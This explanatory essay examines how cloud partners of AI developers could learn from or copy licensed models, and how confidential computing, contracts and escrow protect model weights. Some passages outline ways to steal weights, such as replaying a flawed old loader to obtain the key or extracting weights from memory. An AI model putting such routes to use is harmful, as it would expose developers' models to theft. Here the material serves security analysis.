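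The staff had access to the contracts, so their findings are stronger evidence than press reports with unnamed sources. But they had to protect trade secrets, so they blacked out many passages and usually referred only to "one" cloud partner or "at least one" partnership. Such a finding could concern Microsoft, Amazon or Google. The documents also predate the October 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI and most of Amazon's and Google's investment in Anthropic.

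### What the companies' documents showed

| What the cloud partner obtained | How widely the staff found it | Does encrypting the weights prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Some access to models, training methods or source code, in certain cases with rights to test or commercialise them | Multiple partnerships | It prevents copying of the weights, but not of the methods or code |
| Exchanges of engineers with the developer | At least one partnership | No |
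| Figures on the developer's customers and revenue | At least one cloud partner | No |
| The model's answers, for training the partner's own models | At least one cloud partner, which planned to do this | No |
| The developer's help in designing AI chips | Multiple cloud partners | No |
| Data on how often cloud customers use rival models | At least one cloud partner | No |

The training methods matter most to a partner that wants to build its own models. One cloud company wrote that a partnership would help it learn "the 'art' of refining and reinforcing these types of models" more quickly. Another document described partnerships as a "bridge" until the company's own model became competitive. An early list of possible joint work in one partnership included "pretraining algorithmic insights", meaning lessons about the main training run. One of the five companies wrote about the risk of cloud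 partners "cloning" their partners' research.

Not every partner wanted to build a rival. Executives at one cloud company agreed that it made no sense to pay for their own generative AI development on top of investing in a developer. Such a partner has less use for the developer's methods, but it could change its mind later and would still have whatever it had learned.

People carry much of this knowledge between companies. One company told the FTC that embedded employees were "the primary vehicle" for transferring information about IP and technology. An engineer who spends a year with a training team keeps what they learned after the contract ends. A cloud company can also hire a developer's staff. In 2024 Microsoft, Google and Amazon each made a deal with a smaller AI company (Inflection, Character.AI and Adept, respectively) that reportedly combined hiring its experts with licensing its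 technology. Suleyman came to Microsoft from Inflection.

The business information is less useful for building a model but helps a partner compete. One cloud company saw weekly revenue trends and updates on its partner's customers. A document described one partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" for the future needs of AI infrastructure. A cloud company can use this information to decide where to build data centres and which of the developer's products to imitate.

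### The dissent and the companies' replies

Commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak supported publishing the findings but objected to Section 5, in which the staff discussed how the partnerships might affect competition. Ferguson argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions, and told readers to skip that section or read it with "tremendous skepticism" (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025). Holyoak agreed but valued the unusually detailed view of the partnerships, and suggested that future work might examine whether such agreements contain terms that restrict free speech (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, 2025).

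The two commissioners' objection is fair as applied to the forecasts, but it does little to weaken the factual findings, most of which are in Section 4, which neither of them disputed. The remarks about "cloning" and learning the "art" are in Section 5, but they are quotations from the companies' own documents, not guesses by the staff.

Microsoft's deputy general counsel, Rima Alaily, defended the company's partnership with OpenAI, telling Bloomberg that it had "enabled one of the most successful AI startups in the world", according to PYMNTS. That may well be true even if Microsoft also learned a great deal from OpenAI. Mathews (2024) reported that when the inquiry opened a year earlier, Google said it hoped the study would expose companies that were less open than Google Cloud, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon declined to comment. The law firm Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy*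 (2025) called the report's significance uncertain under the Trump administration.

### How work on a chip reveals a model

Anthropic helps Amazon design its Trainium chips. In a November 2024 announcement that the FTC quotes, Anthropic said it was working closely with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip unit, on future generations of Trainium. Programs use the chip through Neuron, a software kit that works only with Amazon's own AI chips. Neither company has published what Anthropic tells Amazon's engineers, but joint work of this kind usually goes something like this:

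1. The developer rewrites the parts of its software that control the chip directly. These include kernels, short programs that each carry out one type of calculation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers.
2. It runs a model and measures how long each kernel takes, how much memory it needs and how long the chips wait for data from one another.
3. It shows the slow kernels to the chip company's engineers. To speed them up, the engineers need to know the size of the tables, the precision of the numbers and the order of the calculations, which together describe much of the model's architecture.
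4. The chip designers ask what models will need by the time the next chip is ready. To answer, the developer has to describe models that it hasn't built yet.

A cloud company can infer a lot about a model's design from a few figures. Suppose a developer says that its model has a trillion weights and that producing one token takes about 100 billion multiplications by weights. A model multiplies each weight it uses roughly once per token, so this one uses only about a tenth of its weights for each token. A chip engineer would probably recognise this as a "mixture of experts", a design that sends each token through a few of the model's many specialised parts. The cloud company could then try the same proportions in its own model.

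Encrypting the weights doesn't stop a chip partner from learning details of a model's design, because the developer shares them on purpose. The developer could fill its test programs with random numbers instead of real weights, and the chip would run them at much the same speed. The partner would then never handle the real weights, but it would still see the size of the weight tables. The developer could also ask the partner to bar its chip designers from sharing what they learn with the people who build the partner's own models. It is unknown whether Amazon has made Anthropic any such promise.

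The loss is limited, because the partner would still need the training methods and a training run of its own. Cloud companies also have ordinary commercial reasons to work on chips with a developer. A participant in one partnership estimated that joint design had improved the performance of the cloud partner's chips relative to their price. One cloud company wanted to ensure that a major developer was not training its models only on a competitor's chips.

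### Microsoft and OpenAI's chip designs

A developer that designs its own chip doesn't have to explain its models to a partner's chip team. OpenAI has designed one, but Microsoft has rights to the design.

In June 2026 OpenAI and Broadcom presented Jalapeño, a chip for running finished models. OpenAI did the core design and Broadcom contributed its knowledge of connectivity, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). OpenAI (2026) wrote that it drew on its plans for future models, its kernels and the systems that serve its users when designing the chip. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware work, said the engineers had optimised it for the memory and networking patterns that matter most to the best models. Microsoft could therefore learn something from the chip's detailed design about how OpenAI expects its models to develop. Nobody could use the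 design to reconstruct a particular GPT model, since OpenAI says the chip is flexible enough to run all large language models.

Under the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research IP, meaning its confidential methods, would end by 2030 at the latest. IP related to data-centre hardware did not count as research IP, so Microsoft might be able to keep learning about OpenAI's methods from it after those rights end. For example, a researcher's note that the next model will need twice as much memory for long conversations would probably be research IP, but the same fact in a chip specification might count as hardware IP. The companies have not published a rule for such cases.

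Nadella said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that Microsoft would first build OpenAI's system designs for OpenAI and then extend them. He also said Microsoft had earlier given OpenAI some of its own IP to help OpenAI get started. In *Microsoft will use OpenAI custom chip effort to inform its own*, Nusca (2025) took the remarks to mean that Microsoft would use what it learned to build its own custom chips.

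There is little public evidence that Microsoft has used the chip design in a product of its own yet. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil "Jalapeño," a custom chip built for LLM inference* reports that Microsoft is expected to buy 40% of the Jalapeño chips. Peddie had reported earlier, in *OpenAI’s $180B chip bet hits a wall*, that Broadcom wanted Microsoft to commit to that share before Broadcom released money for the first phase, and that Microsoft had not yet agreed. Even if Microsoft buys the finished chips, it would not be using the design in its own product.

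In October 2026 Microsoft said it would make its own chip, Maia, the main hardware for running AI across its products, starting in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft bets on home-grown AI chip to challenge Nvidia* (2026). It is not publicly known whether Maia contains any of OpenAI's designs, but OpenAI did influence an early version. In a 2023 statement quoted by the FTC, Altman said the two companies had refined Maia together and tested it with OpenAI's models. Microsoft therefore had OpenAI's help with a chip two years before the companies announced any right to OpenAI's hardware IP.

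### Models that a partner derives from the original

The clearest use of OpenAI's IP in Microsoft's products involves models. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Nadella gave an Excel agent and an "analyst" as examples of products for which Microsoft would fine-tune OpenAI's models. To do this with reinforcement learning, Microsoft might proceed as follows:

1. It collects thousands of spreadsheet tasks that have results a program can check.
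2. An OpenAI model attempts each task many times, and the program scores the attempts.
3. The training software changes the model's weights slightly, so that successful attempts become more likely.
4. Microsoft repeats this until the model stops improving, then saves the changed weights as a new model.

Microsoft would have paid only for the last part of the training. The new model's command of language, and most of its other abilities, would come from OpenAI's much more expensive work.

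A partner that customises a model doesn't always need to save a complete new one. In a common method called low-rank adaptation, the original weights stay as they are and training produces a small correction to them. If *W* is one table of the original weights, the customised model uses *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are two much smaller tables. If *W* has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it contains 100 million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, together they contain 320,000, about 0.3% as many. The partner could own *B* and *A* but couldn't use them without *W*.

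Encrypting the weights makes the most difference when a partner fine-tunes a model. If the partner can do this only inside a protected area, it can sell the customised version but can't move it elsewhere or examine its internals. With a readable copy of the weights, it could move the customised version to any machine and keep building on it.

Even with encryption, the partner keeps the tasks, the scoring program, and what it has learned about which training works. Microsoft could use the same spreadsheet tasks to train one of its MAI models. The developer has no obvious claim to these materials, since the partner made them.

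It is unclear how far Microsoft's right to derive new models extends. During the November 2023 crisis, in remarks quoted by the FTC, Nadella claimed that Microsoft had the right "to continue the innovation" without OpenAI, as well as to serve the existing product. That suggests a right to develop the models further, but the contract is secret. It is also unknown whether OpenAI has any right to Microsoft's improvements.

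### Training on a model's answers

The FTC found that at least one cloud company had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. The company wrote internally that this "could both accelerate our development efforts" and help it judge the value of high-quality training data. FTC staff did not disclose which company it was, what its contract allowed or whether it went ahead.

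Training a model on another model's answers is called distillation. The larger model is the teacher and the smaller one is the student:

1. The partner gathers prompts, such as customers' questions or programming tasks.
2. The teacher answers each prompt, often several times.
3. The partner discards the poor answers, for example programs that fail a test.
4. The student tries to predict the remaining answers one token at a time, and training adjusts its weights to make the teacher's tokens more likely.

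The student is cheaper to run and can perform nearly as well as the teacher on the kinds of tasks the prompts cover, but it usually does worse on others.

How much the student learns from each answer depends on what the partner can see. A model assigns a probability to every possible token before it picks one. Suppose the teacher has to complete "After the announcement, the shares" and gives 60% to "rose", 30% to "fell" and 10% to everything else. If the partner sees only the finished text, it sees only the word the teacher picked, and training minimises −log *q*(*y*), where *q*(*y*) is the probability that the student gave to that word, *y*. If the partner can see all the teacher's probabilities *p*, it can instead minimise the sum of *p*(*y*) log(*p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*)) over every possible token *y*, which is zero only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's exactly. The student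 then also learns that "fell" was a serious alternative, so it needs fewer answers to learn the same amount.

Encrypting the weights can't prevent distillation, because the partner, as the user, has to receive the answers in readable form. But it can make distillation slower and easier to notice. A partner with a readable copy of the model can get the model's full output probabilities for as many prompts as it likes, without the developer knowing. A partner that has to send requests to the developer's service gets only what the service returns, and the developer can count the requests. The developer loses much of this advantage if the partner runs the service itself, as Amazon does on Bedrock.

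Whether a partner may distil a model depends mainly on the contract. A contract may let a partner show a model's answers to customers without letting it train a competing model on them. Amazon may use Anthropic's models in its own services, but it is unknown whether that covers training Amazon's models on Claude's answers. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, did not dispute that Microsoft could distil OpenAI's models, but neither company has published a term that allows it.

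The contract would also have to specify what happens to the student model when the licence ends. A duty to delete OpenAI's weights would presumably cover a fine-tuned GPT model, but a distilled model may contain none of those weights. If Microsoft trained one in 2031, it could keep using that model after its licence expired in 2032, unless the contract also covered models trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

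## What does hiding the weights protect when the host has a right to the model?

A cloud partner can learn a developer's methods and train on its model's answers without seeing the weights. Hiding the weights protects only the weight file, which a partner with broad rights may already have. Confidential computing still keeps the weights from people who can access the partner's machines but don't share its rights, such as a dishonest technician or a hacker. The value of this protection depends mainly on whether the partner keeps a readable licensed copy and how well it guards that copy.

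### Two views of a licensed partner

Encrypting a model against a company that is entitled to it looks pointless. If Microsoft's licence entitles it to OpenAI's weights, Microsoft can ask for the file, and encryption on Azure hides nothing from it. OpenAI would still need a secure key service and a way to check every version of the loader, and its engineers would have to find faults without the debugging tools that protected areas switch off. A thief would take whichever copy was easier to steal. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic writes that security is "fundamentally about the strength of the weakest link", and an unencrypted licensed copy could well be that link.

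The opposing view is that a company's right to a model does not extend to everyone who can reach its machines. A licence lets Microsoft use a model through the staff and systems it chooses, but gives no rights to a technician who replaces failed disks, a hacker with a stolen password or a foreign government. The licence also covers only certain models for a certain period, and the host's machines may hold others, including models the developer is still training.

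Hosted copies are also likely to be in more places than a licensed copy. A cloud company serves a popular model from many data centres, while the engineers who adapt the licensed copy could work at one well-guarded site. Encrypting the hosted copies might therefore leave one place, rather than dozens, where a thief could find readable weights.

A company may have permission that the people who work for it lack, as an incident in April 2026 showed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's review of Anthropic's report of the same name, describes how contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained an API key. Their employers worked for Anthropic, but the contractors had no right to the key, which gave them access to several models, including the unreleased Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. Anthropic ended the access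 within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody reached the weights. If the contractors had copied the weights, cancelling the key would not have recovered them.

### Who might take the weights

| Who might take or misuse the weights | Does hiding help if the partner has no licensed copy? | Does it help if the partner has a readable licensed copy? |
|---|---|---|
| The partner, within its licence | There is nothing to prevent | There is nothing to prevent |
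| The partner, exceeding its licence | Yes, considerably | Only for models that the partner has no copy of |
| A rogue employee of the partner | Yes, considerably | Yes, against staff who can't reach the licensed copy |
| An outside intruder | Yes, considerably | Yes, if the licensed copy is harder to reach |
| A government that compels the host | Yes, unless it can also compel the developer | Rarely, because it can demand the licensed copy |

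A partner that stays within its licence may not need the weights. Amazon can answer shoppers' questions with Claude by sending requests to Bedrock, so it loses nothing if the weights are hidden. But if Microsoft's licence entitles it to readable weights, OpenAI would break its promise by hiding them, and would not prevent any misuse.

A partner's executives might also decide to exceed its licence, for example by using a hosted model to improve a rival one. On ordinary machines, an administrator could copy a server's memory and pass it off as maintenance. If the machines were protected, the company would have to defeat its own hardware's security, which would take specialists and be much harder to explain as an accident. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on this kind of hosting, points out that the same protections can secure customers' queries. A host caught breaking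 them would therefore lose its customers' trust as well as the developer's. Whoever physically controls the hardware may still be able to defeat these protections.

If the partner already has a readable licensed copy, it can misuse that copy without accessing the protected machines. Hiding the hosted weights would then protect only models outside the licence, such as one still in training. When a licence ends, the developer can stop releasing the key to an encrypted copy, but it has to trust the partner to delete a readable one.

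Confidential computing is more useful against a rogue employee, even at a licensed partner. Many people maintain a cloud company's servers, storage and networks, and most of them can't read the hosted copies of a model if those copies are encrypted. Encrypting the hosted copies doesn't stop an employee whose job is to work on the licensed copy, but the partner can limit access to that copy to far fewer people. According to the blogger's review, Anthropic requires two people to approve access to its own weights, makes privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour and limits how fast data can leave its network. Microsoft could apply similar rules to its copies of OpenAI's models, but neither company has announced any.

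An outside intruder who takes over an administrator's account has that administrator's powers, so the same defence applies. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways around it. The intruder could copy the encrypted file and keep it until someone steals the key or breaks the encryption. They could also start an old version of the loader with a known flaw. If the key service still accepts that version's fingerprint, it will send the key to a program the intruder knows how to control.

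The developer must therefore revoke its approval of old loaders. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also recommend logging every use of the key and, for particularly risky models, keeping the key service offline until a server needs to load the weights. None of these measures protects a readable licensed copy, so an intruder who can reach one doesn't need to get around them.

A government might order a host to hand over whatever is on its machines. The essay on private clouds argues that a subpoena can't force a provider to disclose queries it can't read. The same reasoning applies to weights, since a host without the key can hand over only an encrypted file. The government could then order the developer to release the key, or the host to help break the protection. Encryption helps most when a government has power over the host but not the developer, as a foreign government might when an American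 cloud company runs a data centre in its country.

A licensed copy weakens this defence because the government can demand that copy instead. The partner could make this harder by keeping the copy, and everyone able to fetch it, in another country. The US government has power over both Microsoft and OpenAI, so encryption couldn't keep OpenAI's weights from it for long. But if only OpenAI had the key, the government would at least have to approach OpenAI, whereas Microsoft could hand over a readable copy without OpenAI's knowledge. Either way, a government could order the host to switch the model off, because, as Cohere notes, whoever operates the machines can still stop or restart the protected environment.

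### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented because nobody has published reliable estimates of these risks. Suppose that in any year a model's weights have a 2% chance of leaking from the developer and a 3% chance of leaking through the host's operators. If the partner also has a readable licensed copy, that copy has a 2% chance of leaking. Assume that the three risks are independent and that confidential computing cuts the risk from the operators from 3% to 0.3%.

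The weights stay secret only if none of the copies leaks. If *d* is the developer's risk, *h* the risk from the host's operators and *c* the risk from the licensed copy, the chance of at least one leak in a year is

1 − (1 − *d*)(1 − *h*)(1 − *c*).

Without a licensed copy, *c* is zero and the total risk is 1 − 0.98 × 0.97, or 4.94%. Confidential computing reduces it to 1 − 0.98 × 0.997, or 2.29%, a cut of about 54%. With a licensed copy, the total risk is 1 − 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.98, or 6.84%. Confidential computing reduces it to 4.25%, a cut of about 38%.

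The table adds a licensed copy that the partner guards much better and one that it guards much worse.

| Yearly risk from the licensed copy | Total risk on ordinary machines | Total risk with confidential computing | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| No licensed copy | 4.94% | 2.29% | 54% |
| 0.2% | 5.13% | 2.49% | 51% |
| 2% | 6.84% | 4.25% | 38% |
| 10% | 14.45% | 12.06% | 16% |

As the licensed copy gets riskier, encrypting the hosted weights with confidential computing removes a smaller share of the total risk, but the absolute reduction hardly changes. It is about 2.6 percentage points without a licensed copy and 2.4 points when the copy has a 10% chance of leaking. Confidential computing is therefore still useful when the partner also has a licence, but it may not be the best use of the next dollar. Halving a 10% risk from the licensed copy removes about 4.8 points, twice as much as confidential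 computing does.

A developer can also lose everything it gained from encryption by granting a licence. If it encrypts the hosted copy but hands over an unencrypted one with a 2.7% chance of leaking each year, the total risk returns to 4.94%. It could avoid most of this by encrypting the licensed copy too. If that cut the copy's risk by the same nine-tenths, from 2% to 0.2%, the total would be 2.49%.

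Assuming independence overstates the benefit of confidential computing, because one intruder in Microsoft's network might be able to reach both the hosted and the licensed copy. If any intruder who takes the licensed copy could also have taken the hosted one from an ordinary machine, the operators' 3% risk already includes the licensed copy's 2%, and the total on ordinary machines is 4.94%. Confidential computing then reduces only the remaining 1%, to 0.1%, which lowers the total to about 4.06%, a cut of only 18%. A partner can avoid some of this overlap by keeping the licensed copy on a separate network with separate administrators.

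Yearly risks also add up, since nobody can undo a leak. If the risks are independent and the licensed copy carries a 2% yearly risk, the chance of at least one leak over six years would be about 35% on ordinary machines and 23% with confidential computing. Some of the models would be obsolete by then, so a late leak would harm the developer less, though an old model could still be dangerous if misused.

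### Do Anthropic's security promises cover its hosts?

The 3% in the example represents the risk hardest to judge from outside, because hosts reveal little about how easily their own people could copy a model. Anthropic and one of its critics have argued publicly over whether the company promised to guard against this risk.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) is a voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks from the company's models. The disputed text is version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025. For models that needed its "ASL-3" level of security, Anthropic promised to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", including attempts by criminal hackers, corporate espionage teams and internal employees. The policy also required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard in a partner's environment.

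The policy did not promise protection against "sophisticated insiders", defined as insiders who had standing access to "systems that process model weights" or could request temporary access. It also did not promise protection against state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic, or against about ten other groups with state-level resources.

Version 2.2 of the policy introduced the exclusion of sophisticated insiders, which Anthropic (2026) describes as a minor revision to a footnote. Until then, the policy excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic explained in the changelog that the biological and chemical threats it was worried about involved large numbers of people using unguarded models, and that this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a way of talking a model out of its safeguards, than through theft. It added that few employees would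 be able to steal a model.

Habryka (November 2025) argued in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, that Anthropic was probably breaking its promise to withstand corporate espionage teams. According to the post, Claude was available in many of Amazon's and Google's cloud regions, so its weights were probably in many of their ordinary data centres. An executive at either company could order a corporate espionage team to steal the weights. The team could alter access logs or redirect a new copy of the model to a different machine, and with physical access it could extract the weights from memory.

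Habryka made the same argument about Microsoft, which had just announced that it would offer Claude on Foundry. He suspected that Microsoft's data centres were less secure than the other two companies'. The argument is weaker for Microsoft, because Claude may not have run on Microsoft's machines for Foundry's first customers.

Two Anthropic employees replied in the comments, and their answers did not quite match. Jason Clinton, the deputy chief information security officer, wrote that Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deployed its models, including clouds, but said he couldn't discuss specific partners. Holden Karnofsky wrote that the attack Habryka described was outside the policy's scope because of the May change. Both answers could be true, because Anthropic might well apply its usual controls in Amazon's data centres without promising that they would stop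 Amazon's own executives.

Habryka and Karnofsky then argued about who counts as an insider. Habryka thought the word meant Anthropic's own staff, perhaps 50 to 100 of whom had the relevant access. He estimated that the exclusion would apply to 2,000 to 3,000 people if the word also covered people at the cloud companies. Karnofsky replied that he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights, and didn't believe thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had it. He conceded that he didn't know why the policy instead referred to access to "systems that process model weights".

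This concession helps Habryka's case. If only authorised people count as sophisticated insiders, a data-centre manager who can walk up to the servers but has no permission to see the weights does not count, so the promise covers an attack by that manager. Karnofsky later agreed that such people were in scope. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, though he said he did not know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' security. By the end, the two disagreed mostly about whether such a person could get the weights out, and no public information settles that question.

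Habryka's reading also fits the rest of the policy better. Anthropic listed "internal employees" among the attackers, and in its changelog it justified the exclusion by citing the small number of *employees* who could steal a model. Neither phrase naturally describes an executive at Amazon. But Habryka did not show that the weights were easy to take, and he acknowledged limited confidence on this point.

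They also disagreed about how likely such a theft was. Karnofsky doubted that the cloud companies had teams for stealing from partners, or that their executives would approve of it while AI had roughly its current abilities. He was mainly worried about individuals and small terrorist groups, and thought that stopping most opportunistic thieves was enough. Habryka put the chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable team at about 50%, and the chance that one of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6%. Both numbers are guesses, but even Habryka considered the theft unlikely, and he compared the scandal it would cause to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. He complained that Anthropic had promised more than it was doing, though he did not call its choice reckless.

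Habryka also said he didn't know whether good security at Anthropic would be good for the world. Another commenter suggested that poor security might slow the race between AI companies, because a developer would hesitate to spend $100 billion on a model that competitors could steal. But people with worse intentions could steal it too, so this is at best a reason to share models with chosen outsiders.

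### What the policy promises now

Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version. Anthropic instead rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and dropped the detailed list of attackers. The current text appears to be version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and doesn't mention cloud hosts. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, but the policy no longer specifies whom they should stop. The policy also requires Anthropic's responsible scaling officer to check that major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, are consistent with it.

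The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to following alone. For models that could help people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapons, it recommends precautions against "opportunistic theft". That term hardly describes a cloud company deciding to copy a model from its own machines.

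The recommendations are much stricter for AI that can automate the work of top research teams. Developers of such AI should have security roughly at RAND's fourth level, which in effect requires keys that never leave a protected area. They should also guard against malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including the chief executive. The commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* welcomed both points. In its roadmap, Anthropic considers it plausible that its models will reach this threshold as soon as early 2027, so what its hosts can read may soon matter more than it did in 2025.

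Anthropic's risk reports still list the attackers it considers. According to the blogger's review of the August 2026 report, Anthropic's protections are meant to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states with new methods of attack. Anthropic admits that neither it nor any other leading developer can currently stop those insiders or states. It also warns that its exposure grows as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security is uneven. That comes close to Habryka's concern, but the review doesn't mention whether a provider's own executives count as spies or as insiders. Anthropic lists ten of its security measures and has redacted caveats to six.

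### Anthropic's work on confidential inference

In June 2025, Anthropic and Pattern Labs (now Irregular) published a paper on how to keep a model secret from its host. In the paper, the developer, the host and the customer each treat the other two as potential attackers. A dishonest executive at the host therefore counts as a threat, although Karnofsky had placed such an executive outside the scope of Anthropic's policy.

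Habryka took the paper as evidence that the data centres Anthropic used did not yet meet the paper's recommendations. This is a reasonable guess, but the paper describes a design, not how Anthropic runs Claude. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell confidential computing services that offer some of the necessary guarantees, but they don't say whether Anthropic uses those services to protect its weights.

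One of their suggestions is to keep the weights of the most dangerous models secret from the start of training, so that even the developer can't read them directly. The developer would then have no readable file to give a licensed partner. It could license the model only for use on protected machines, so the partner's copy would be no easier to steal than the hosted one.

Anthropic has not made this a priority. In February 2026 it listed possible "moonshot" security projects, which now appear in its *Previous goals*. One was to study whether it could use confidential computing throughout the development of its models. Another was to try having everyone at Anthropic use the models through an API, without handling the weights. In April it chose two other projects.

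One of these was a small prototype of a research environment with extreme security, including isolated networks. In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be practical within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments and planned to run finished models in isolated ones soon. It had put little work into the physical security they need, though. Isolation keeps outsiders away from a network, but on a rented machine it doesn't by itself stop the host from reading the memory.

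The other project, now called inference verification, checks that an answer came from a particular set of weights. Anthropic built a prototype that runs on its live systems. The check could reveal that someone had secretly altered or replaced a model, but not that someone had copied it, because the original would keep producing the same answers.

In October, Anthropic also added goals for the physical security of data centres, explaining that these matter more as it builds its own. If a model ran only in those data centres, Anthropic would have no outside host to hide the weights from. But it has committed to buying hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing from other companies into the 2030s, so copies of its models will be on their machines for years.

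### A rival host without a licence

SpaceX, whose subsidiary SpaceXAI makes the rival Grok models, is one of these suppliers. The public record suggests that it has no licence to Claude. If so, using the weights for anything except running the model for Anthropic would be a breach.

Hiding the weights therefore protects more against SpaceX than against Microsoft. In the invented example, SpaceX belongs in the row without a licensed copy, where encryption cuts the total risk by more than half. Misuse would also be easier to recognise, because a SpaceXAI engineer would have no obvious reason to hold a readable copy of Claude, whereas a Microsoft engineer may have a readable copy of an OpenAI model as part of their job.

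SpaceX has a strong financial reason not to steal from Anthropic, since it would risk losing a large customer. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that Anthropic's commitment is worth about 63% of SpaceX's revenue in a year. The risk of losing that business matters less to an employee who wants to help Grok catch up, and to the company itself if the contract is about to end.

The contract could end on only 90 days' notice. If Anthropic left, it would want every copy of Claude on SpaceX's machines to become useless. It could make encrypted copies useless by withholding the key, but on ordinary machines it would have to trust that SpaceX had not kept a copy. Anthropic could also limit the damage by keeping its most capable models elsewhere, but it has not disclosed which models it runs on SpaceX's machines.

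Anthropic's current policy recommends protecting weights against the strongest plausible attackers once AI can automate top-level research, but companies bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime need not treat one another as threats to their weights. Without such a regime, SpaceX, as a rival, would be a potential attacker that already has the model in its own data centre.

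## What can each side enforce when the keys and the contract disagree?

A host like SpaceX may be able to read a model that it has no right to use. Conversely, a partner may have a right to a model's weights while the developer holds the only key and refuses to release it. Courts can resolve either dispute, but they often take months or years. Until then, the company with the key or the readable copy decides who runs the model.

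As far as is publicly known, no court has decided such a case between a developer and a cloud partner, so lawyers have to reason from disputes over older technology, including case-tracking software and a vending machine for French fries. OpenAI, Anthropic and their main partners are American companies, so American law probably governs most of their contracts.

### When the developer withholds the key

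Suppose a developer has given its partner an encrypted copy of a model and runs the key service itself. The licence lasts until 2032, but the two companies fall out in 2029 and the developer sets the key service to refuse the partner's requests. Servers that have already loaded the model can keep running it until they restart, but after that the partner has only an encrypted copy it can't decrypt.

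The partner could sue for breach of contract, but it would have to show that the developer had promised to supply the key. Microsoft and OpenAI have announced only a permission to use the models, which does not by itself oblige OpenAI to deliver them. A court might infer a duty to deliver, since a licence is useless if the partner cannot read the weights, but a partner would be much safer with the duty in writing.

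The usual remedy is damages, a sum meant to put the partner where it would have been if the developer had kept its promise. Suppose the partner earns $2 million a day from products that use the model, and needs 30 days to install a substitute that earns $1.2 million a day. Its loss over a year is 30 × $2 million plus 335 × $0.8 million, or $328 million. The partner can't leave its products switched off and charge the developer for the whole loss, because damages don't cover losses it could reasonably have avoided. If the contract caps liability at $100 million, and large companies often agree to such caps, the partner bears the other $228 million.

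A court can also order the developer to do what it promised, which lawyers call specific performance. Courts do this mainly when money is a poor substitute, as with a painting or land. A partner could argue that no other model is as good, though this would be harder for Microsoft to argue because its Copilot already uses models from several developers. A judge could at least check compliance easily, since releasing a key is a single act.

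In advice reprinted in *Bankruptcy and Insolvency Issues*, a chapter from a licensing textbook, the lawyer Heather Meeker warns that courts are reluctant to force a company to grant a licence. She recommends that the contract grant the licence immediately but let the partner use it only after a stated event. The law firm Finnegan gives the same advice for bankruptcies, reasoning that "you cannot retain rights you never had".

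### Leaving a copy with a third party

A partner that doesn't want to depend on a court can ask for escrow. The developer deposits a copy of its technology with an independent agent, who gives it to the partner if any of several agreed events occurs. Software companies have long done this with source code, and Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow* describes a version for AI systems.

The two sides bargain hardest over which events trigger a release from escrow. According to Meeker, developers seldom object to a release if they go out of business, but they resist one triggered by poor maintenance or by a change of ownership, which could scare off a buyer. Codekeeper suggests adding events such as the developer voluntarily withdrawing or replacing a model. A list limited to insolvency would not have helped Microsoft in November 2023, when OpenAI risked losing its staff but was not bankrupt.

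Escrow can also be slow because agents avoid risk. According to the textbook chapter, they usually wait for a court order if the developer objects. Meeker adds that developers often fail to update their deposits. An AI developer would have to deposit every new model, along with the code that runs it.

If the partner already has the encrypted weights, the agent needs to store only the key. The companies could also split the key so that no one holds all of it. In a method called secret sharing, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each party gets one point on the line. Say the key is 20 and the line rises by 3 at each step. The developer gets 23 (the height at step one), the partner 26 and the agent 29. The partner and the agent can work out from their two points that the line rises by 3, and so that it starts at 20. One point alone fits any key. (Real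 systems use much larger numbers and a kind of arithmetic that wraps around, so that a single share gives nothing away.)

Normally, the developer and the partner would each send their share of the key to the protected machine, which would combine them. If the developer refused, the agent would send its share instead. Because the partner never sees the key or the weights, the agent could release its share while an arbitrator was still deciding the dispute, and withdraw it if the developer won. Releasing a readable file that early would be much riskier because nobody could take it back.

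### When the developer goes bankrupt

Escrow of model weights is becoming more common as AI companies fail, according to the law firm Baker Donelson's guide *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*. American law also gives licensees some protection.

A bankrupt company in the United States may reject contracts that both sides still have to perform. In 1985 a federal appeals court let a bankrupt company, Richmond Metal Finishers, cancel Lubrizol's licence to a metal-coating process, although Lubrizol had already paid a good deal for it. The U.S. Congress responded in 1988 by adding what is now Section 365(n) of the U.S. Bankruptcy Code. It works like this:

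1. The bankrupt developer, or the trustee who runs its affairs, rejects the licence.
2. The partner either treats the licence as over and claims damages, or keeps its rights for the rest of the term.
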